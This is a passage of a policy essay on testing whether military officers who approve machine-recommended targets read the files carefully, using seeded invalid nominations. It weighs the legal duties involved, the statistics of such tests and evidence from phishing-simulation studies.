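These difficulties all arise because the tested officer's approval can lead to a real attack. The test team could avoid most of them by disconnecting the officer's whole console for a session. The screen would show the ordinary queue with some seeds added, while a colleague made the real decisions at another console. Real coordinates would be much less dangerous because no approval from the disconnected console could release a weapon, although someone could still pass an approval on by telephone.

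Officers would have to know that some of their sessions were disconnected, or they would lose trust in the organisation once they found out. They should not be able to guess which ones, because an officer who wrongly believed a session was only a test might approve real nominations carelessly.

### Live queue, replay or simulator

The simplest way to avoid danger is to test away from real operations. A replay uses files from past cases, and a simulator creates new ones on a replica of the approval software. The table compares these with the two ways of testing during real operations.

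| Version | Realism | Danger | Effect on real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds in the live queue | Highest, if the files are convincing | A failed block could kill people | Delays whatever is behind the seed |
| Disconnected console | Almost as high, if the officer can't tell | Low, unless information leaves the room | Little delay, but takes a second officer |
| Replay of past cases | Real files, but the officer knows it is a test | Very low | Takes the officer away from the queue |
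| Simulator | Depends on the replica, and the officer knows it is a test | Very low | Takes the officer away from the queue |

Live seeding takes the least staff time. If an officer reviews four seeded nominations in a ten-hour shift and each takes three minutes, the tests take only 12 minutes. But each seed could delay the review of a real nomination by up to three minutes. This hardly matters for an attack planned for next week, whereas a vehicle that is about to drive away may be gone by then. Controllers could suspend seeding during emergencies, as Hunter and colleagues suggest for doctors, although the tests would then measure only how carefully officers work in quieter periods.

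Replays of past cases contain real evidence and real mistakes, including some that nobody writing a seed would have imagined. But a past case is only useful if somebody has established what went wrong and what the approver could see at the time. Militaries may keep those details secret even from most of their own staff. Officers could also recognise famous cases, so the test team would have to change names, places and dates without introducing new inconsistencies. Replays also need to include plenty of valid cases, because an officer who receives only past mistakes will soon reject everything.

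A simulator gives the test team full control over the number and type of invalid nominations. It is also feasible, since the Israeli experiments that Schneier reports used one. Its main weakness is that officers know nobody will die and that someone is watching them. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic. The rarity of cancer in the clinic may explain much of that gap, so a simulator in which half the nominations are invalid would probably make officers look more careful than they are. Sessions would need to be long, with few invalid nominations.

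A cautious military would start with simulators and replays, and would try disconnected consoles only if those results left an important question open. Seeding a live queue would produce slightly more realistic results than a disconnected console, but it could kill people, a risk the disconnected console mostly avoids. It seems unlikely to reveal anything that would justify that risk.

### The legal duties

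Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans an attack or decides to carry it out to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Sari notes that the rule is also part of customary law, so it binds countries that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the US. Some states originally wanted to limit the duty to senior commanders, but the UK's manual applies it to anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, down to a single soldier. An approving officer with real power to refuse would therefore have this duty.

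The duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object that the weapon will hit, and it continues until the attack. An officer's perfect score on seeded nominations would not verify any real target, so a force could not use good results to defend a wrongful attack.

Whether a precaution is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the risk to the attacker's own troops and the competing demands on its intelligence resources. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the standard a military has to meet by making further precautions feasible. If seeding invalid nominations clearly reduced wrongful approvals, a lawyer might use this argument to claim that an advanced military should do it. That claim would be new and would need evidence that seeding works.

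The law provides a stronger argument against putting real civilian locations into a live queue. Article 57 also requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. A military that could run a similar test on a disconnected console would struggle to explain why it accepted even a small chance of bombing a school. Seeds also take time the officer could spend verifying real targets. No court appears to have considered either issue.

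In the US, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets on its own once activated. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems that only recommend targets, and they want the Pentagon to extend it to these systems. Such software would fill most approval queues, so the directive provides no basis for requiring or forbidding seeds in those queues. Adding a test function to an autonomous weapon itself might count as a modification that requires a legal review.

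The EU's AI Act would not regulate an approval queue used only by an army, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. If a police force used the same software, the Act could apply, including Article 14, which requires the designers of high-risk systems to take account of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The exclusion in Article 2(3) does not affect the duty to verify targets under Additional Protocol I.

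## What seeded nominations could detect and correct

Airports need about 100 fictional threats per screener to rank their staff with modest reliability. A military could check whether an officer is reading the files at all with far fewer seeded nominations, because an officer who approves by reflex should do much worse than a careful one. Getting that officer to read more carefully is harder. The largest body of workplace evidence on this comes from companies that send their own employees fake scam emails.

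### Finding a reflexive approver

Suppose a careful officer rejects 80% of seeded nominations and a reflexive one rejects 20%. The reflexive officer is four times as likely to approve a seed, so each approval multiplies the odds that an officer is reflexive by 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. If the odds start even, four approvals in a row raise them to 256 to 1. A careful officer would approve four seeds in a row only 0.16% of the time.

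The odds that an officer is reflexive will rarely start out even. If one officer in 20 is reflexive, the odds start at 19 to 1 against, and four straight approvals raise them to about 13 to 1 in favour. About 7% of the officers with four straight approvals would be careful ones who had bad luck.

Statisticians call this a sequential test, because the tester updates the odds after every answer and stops once they favor one conclusion strongly enough. If the tester starts from even odds and stops at 256 to 1 in either direction, a test takes six or seven seeds on average and gives the wrong answer about 0.4% of the time. At one seed a day, the test would take about a week, while collecting 100 seeds for a ranking would take 100 days.

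The test is quick only because the two invented officers are so different. An officer who rejects half of the seeds would need 16 seeds on average, and the result would be about equally likely to go either way. Watching for runs of approvals all year would also lead to false accusations. Over 250 seeds, a careful officer has about a 27% chance of approving four in a row at some point, so such a run should prompt a fresh test rather than a reprimand.

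A single failure means very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails at a Californian healthcare organisation, which sent each of its 19,789 employees about one a month. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked on at least one bad link, but only 3.5% clicked on four or more.

A commander can check whether a team reads its files by pooling the officers' answers, without judging anyone individually. If thirty officers each get one seed a day, they produce 100 answers in less than four days, enough to estimate the team's rejection rate to within about eight percentage points.

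### Obvious and impossible seeds

How much an approval reveals about an officer depends on the seed. The next table uses invented approval rates, and its last two columns show how each answer changes the odds that the officer is reflexive.

| Fault in the seed | Careful officers approve | Reflexive officers approve | After an approval | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1% | 10% | Multiply by 10 | Divide by 1.1 |
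| Fair | 20% | 80% | Multiply by 4 | Divide by 4 |
| Nearly invisible | 95% | 99% | Multiply by 1.04 | Divide by 5 |

Even an officer who only skims nominations will reject a proposal to bomb their own headquarters, so ten rejections of such obvious seeds are weaker evidence of careful reading than one rejection of a fair seed. But approving an obvious seed would be alarming. Hunter and colleagues likewise treat accepting an obvious mistake as a stronger sign of over-reliance than accepting a subtle one, and they suggest using mistakes of varying severity when the right threshold is unknown.

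Seeded nominations with nearly invisible faults can make a careful officer look negligent. If the test team believes these seeds are fair, it will multiply the odds that the officer never reads the nominations by 4 each time the officer approves a seed. But a careful officer will approve four in a row 81% of the time, and the team would then be almost certain that this officer never reads them.

Failure rates in phishing tests can depend heavily on the difficulty of the email. In the data from Ho and colleagues, 1.8% of recipients fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) had security staff rate emails in advance by how many clues each contained and how well it fitted the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones. Advance ratings are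 therefore useful, but a team that fails twice as often as another may simply have received harder tests.

An officer who rejects everything would pass any test containing only invalid nominations. The test team therefore also needs nominations it has verified as valid, or a colleague's independent decisions on the same real files.

### Catching more of the real errors

Seeds might also make officers more willing to reject real invalid nominations. Suppose an ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 reviews 1,000 real nominations, 10 of them invalid, and considers a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection equally bad. The observer sets the best criterion for the whole queue, including the seeds. The next table gives the expected results for the real nominations alone.

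| Seeds added | Share of the queue that is invalid | Invalid nominations caught, out of 10 | Valid nominations rejected, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 2% | 3.8 | 2 |
| 53 | 6% | 5.6 | 9 |
| 238 | 20% | 7.6 | 35 |
| 980 | 50% | 8.9 | 105 |

Adding 53 seeds doubles the number of invalid nominations caught but also causes about eight more wrongful rejections. The returns are much worse after that, since catching two more invalid nominations takes another 185 seeds and causes 26 more valid ones to be rejected.

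Seeding also increases total mistakes on real nominations from about 8 to about 14. If wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections are equally bad, the observer's original criterion was already best for a queue with 1% invalid nominations. The 53 seeds are therefore worth adding only if a wrongful approval is more than about three times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

In principle, a commander could get the same result without seeds, because an observer who considered a wrongful approval 6.3 times as bad would choose the same criterion as the one with 53 seeds. But telling drivers to watch for rare events had little effect in the road-hazard experiments, so showing officers seeds may work better than telling them what to value.

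Real officers would probably respond less than the ideal observer. In the road experiments, the drivers' criterion moved a little under 60% as far as the ideal observer's. If officers started from the ideal criterion and moved 60% of the way, the 53 seeds would raise the catch to about 4.4 and wrongful rejections to about 4.

All of this assumes that officers change only how much evidence they demand. The benefit would be larger if officers also started opening photographs they used to skip, because that would improve their sensitivity. With 53 seeds and a d′ of 3 instead of 2.5, the observer would catch 7.2 of the invalid nominations and reject about 8 valid ones. The letter-search experiments by Becker and colleagues hint at a gain in sensitivity but can't establish it.

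Where the tests take place matters more for correction than for detection. A disconnected console, from which no approval can reach a weapon, is enough to find an officer who approves by reflex. To change decisions on real nominations, the seeds have to affect what officers expect when the console is live. That might happen if officers can't tell the two kinds of session apart and form one impression of how common errors are. But if one session in five is disconnected and must hold all 53 seeds, about a quarter of its nominations will be seeds, and officers would probably notice.

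### The price of each mistake

Whether three to one is a good exchange depends on the attack. A wrongful approval can't be reversed, and it may kill a family or waste a missile on a building that the enemy left last week. Wrongly rejecting a planned strike on a bridge may delay it by a day, but wrongly rejecting a strike on a rocket launcher that is about to fire may let the launcher kill people. A force that handles planned and urgent strikes in one queue should probably seed them differently, or not seed the urgent ones at all.

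A quick second review of rejections would greatly improve the trade-off between catching invalid nominations and losing valid ones. With 53 seeds, the ideal observer rejects about 15 of every 1,000 real nominations, six correctly and nine wrongly. A colleague who spent ten minutes on each rejection would finish in two and a half hours and could restore most of the nine valid nominations.

The example also leaves out how repeated testing affects an officer's trust in the software. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may over-correct after a drill and start rejecting good advice. Officers who did so would endanger soldiers waiting for air support.

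### What fake scam emails have changed

Simulated phishing resembles seeding. The tests arrive unannounced during ordinary work, most messages are genuine, and an employee who clicks the link in a test usually lands on a page that explains the mistake. Security staff call this embedded training.

The results are mostly discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months to more than 14,000 employees of a large company. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

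Ho and colleagues found a small benefit from phishing training. They compared four kinds of training page with an error message that didn't mention phishing, and the employees who got training failed 1.7 percentage points less often. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them.

Both experiments sent fake emails to everybody, including the comparison groups, so they measure the effect of the explanation after a mistake, not the effect of being tested. Rozema and Davis measured the effect of a course taken before a single test email. Their 12,511 participants worked for a financial technology company, and a small control group took no course until after the study. Neither lectures nor interactive exercises had a significant effect on clicks.

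The test itself may help as a reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees. A notice that warned of consequences worked at least as well as training material, which few people read. Telling people about their mistake a day later worked as well as telling them at once, and rewards for reporting the emails had no visible benefit. If the same holds for approving officers, a short message after each seed would be enough, and a compulsory course for those who fail would add little.

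*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of monthly tests in which employees who failed had to complete a short training session. *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that unsafe actions among the study's 1,300 employees at 20 companies fell by about half within six months. But the test emails changed from month to month, so part of the fall could be due to later emails being easier. Ho and colleagues make this objection to earlier studies that followed employees over time without an untrained group for comparison.

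People who fail one test often fail the next, which could mean that failing makes another failure more likely or that some people are more careless. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate these explanations using records from 19,341 university employees and 17 rounds of fake emails. Of the people who clicked in one round, 20% clicked in their next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between people, but estimate that clicking and then being shown a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

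The upper estimate rose to 11.1 points when the next email used the same persuasive tactics, and was 4.1 points when it used entirely different ones. The effect almost disappeared when the page combined an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb with a request to report suspicious emails. Hydari and colleagues did not randomly assign people to click, so a tendency to be careless that their statistics failed to capture could explain some of the remaining effect.

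These studies are a better guide to occasional seeding than to heavy seeding. One fake email a month among hundreds of real ones can hardly change anyone's idea of how common scams are, while 53 seeds in 1,000 nominations might. Employees also read email to get other work done, whereas checking nominations is the officer's job. Most employees in these studies got no feedback in a given month because they hadn't clicked, while an officer would hear about every seed. Seeding could therefore work better than simulated phishing has, but a military that adds only a few seeds and a training page should not expect much improvement.

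### How the tests could backfire

Officers may improve only on the faults they have practised, just as the students in the letter searches improved only on letters that appeared in the seeds. Test teams can rotate the faults and copy new ones from real mistakes. They could also keep one kind of fault out of the regular seeds and use it only in a simulator every few months. If scores rise for the regular faults but not for the reserved one, the officers have learned to spot the faults they practised without getting better at finding the other kind.

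An officer who notices a fault, suspects a test and approves anyway because "the system will stop it" is more worrying. With 53 seeds and 10 real invalid nominations, 84% of the faults in the queue are fake, so the suspicion will usually be right. Something similar may have happened in the 2021 phishing study. Of the employees who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Hydari and colleagues also suspect that tests without consequences embolden people.

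The remedy is to count every approved seed as a failure, whatever the officer says afterwards. Officers should also have to name the fault when they reject a nomination, so that they can't pass by rejecting anything that looks like a test. Using fewer seeds also helps. With only ten, half of the faults in the queue would be real, and it would be much harder to justify assuming that a fault was a test.

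Staff will also discuss the tests. An officer who has just failed one about a misidentified bus will probably tell colleagues, who will then pass it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises assigning whole teams or departments to the same version of a phishing experiment for this reason. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* spread its participants over 30 groups and varied the timing of the emails. A military could give each officer different seeds and retire a seed once several people have seen it.

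Officers should be allowed to discuss strange nominations, because this talk also spreads warnings about real errors. Rozema and Davis grouped their results by email and type of training, and in 36% to 55% of these groups somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. In the 2021 study, about a tenth of the reports came within five minutes. Officers could send any suspicious nomination to a controller, who would immediately tell them whether it was a test and alert the rest of the team if it was not.

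Some people will resent being tricked. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns in *Phishing your staff* that fear of punishment can create mistrust and stop people from reporting security incidents. An approving officer who hides a real mistake for fear of a bad record is a far more serious problem than one who fails a test. Lain and colleagues mention that employees who dislike phishing tests may fail them on purpose, and Hunter and colleagues mention that users may switch to AI tools nobody monitors.

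The healthcare organisation that Ho and colleagues studied promised employees that their results would not affect their jobs. A military could make the same promise for isolated failures and publish only team scores. It probably couldn't extend the promise to an officer who fails repeatedly, since that person should not be approving attacks. Thanking people may also help. In the 2021 study, employees who received positive feedback on a report later reported more emails.

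A good score is risky if commanders treat it as proof of sound judgement. An officer who rejects 20 out of 20 seeds could still have a long-run rejection rate as low as 84%, and the score covers only the faults someone thought to plant. A commander might also use a high score to justify speeding up the queue, even though the officer earned it at a slower pace. Every score should therefore come with its uncertainty range, the kinds of fault tested and the pace of work at the time. Audits of real approvals would provide a separate check, as covert tests do at airports.

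### Written reasons, second reviews and a slower pace

The next table compares 53 seeds with three other safeguards for the same 1,000 nominations. It assumes that a review takes three minutes and that the officers behave like the ideal observer.

| Safeguard | Extra work | Invalid nominations caught, out of 10 | How people could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.8 | |
| 53 seeds | 3 hours, plus preparation | 5.6 | Learning to recognise the seeds |
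| Second reviewer | 50 hours | 3.8 to 4.8 | Assuming that the other officer checked |
| Written reason for approval | 17 hours, at one minute each | Unknown | Pasting in the same sentence |
| Six minutes for each review | 50 hours | Unknown | Waiting before starting to read |

The second reviewer looks at everything the first one approved, and either can reject a nomination. The pair would catch 4.8 invalid nominations if their misses were independent and 3.8 if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. Together they would wrongly reject about two valid nominations, compared with nine for the officer whose queue includes seeded nominations. However, a second review takes far more of the officers' time.

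Seeds take more work than the table suggests. If ten experienced officers each spend ten minutes checking every seed before its first use, 53 seeds take 88 hours, not counting the time to write them. Shared among 30 officers, that is about three hours each. A second review also needs no false nominations, so there is no risk of an approved seed reaching a weapon.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, or each may rely on the other. Even then, the benefit of a second reviewer is uncertain, since experiments on pairs of searchers have had mixed results.

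Requiring a written reason for every approval would at least remove the incentive to approve just to save effort. It would be better to ask for details that differ from file to file, such as the date of the last sighting or what the most recent photograph shows, because officers asked to state that a target is lawful would soon settle on a stock phrase. The software could check some of these details automatically, which would reveal skimming on real nominations without deceiving anybody. An officer could still copy the date correctly without noticing that the sighting was six weeks old.

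A slower pace might help officers who are rushing. Lain and colleagues link time pressure with falling for phishing and with skipping the training afterwards. But enforced delays did little for difficult searches in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list other attempts to make people search more thoroughly that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as showing half of the objects at a time or using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet looked at. Approval software that highlights unopened pages might disappoint too. Cutting an officer's daily quota is more promising than a countdown on each file, because it removes a reason to hurry.

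A military can use seeds in a simulator to compare the other safeguards, rather than choosing between them on theory alone. One group of officers could review a set of files under the ordinary rules while another reviewed the same files and wrote a reason for each approval. If written reasons raised the share of seeds rejected from 50% to 70%, about 95 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
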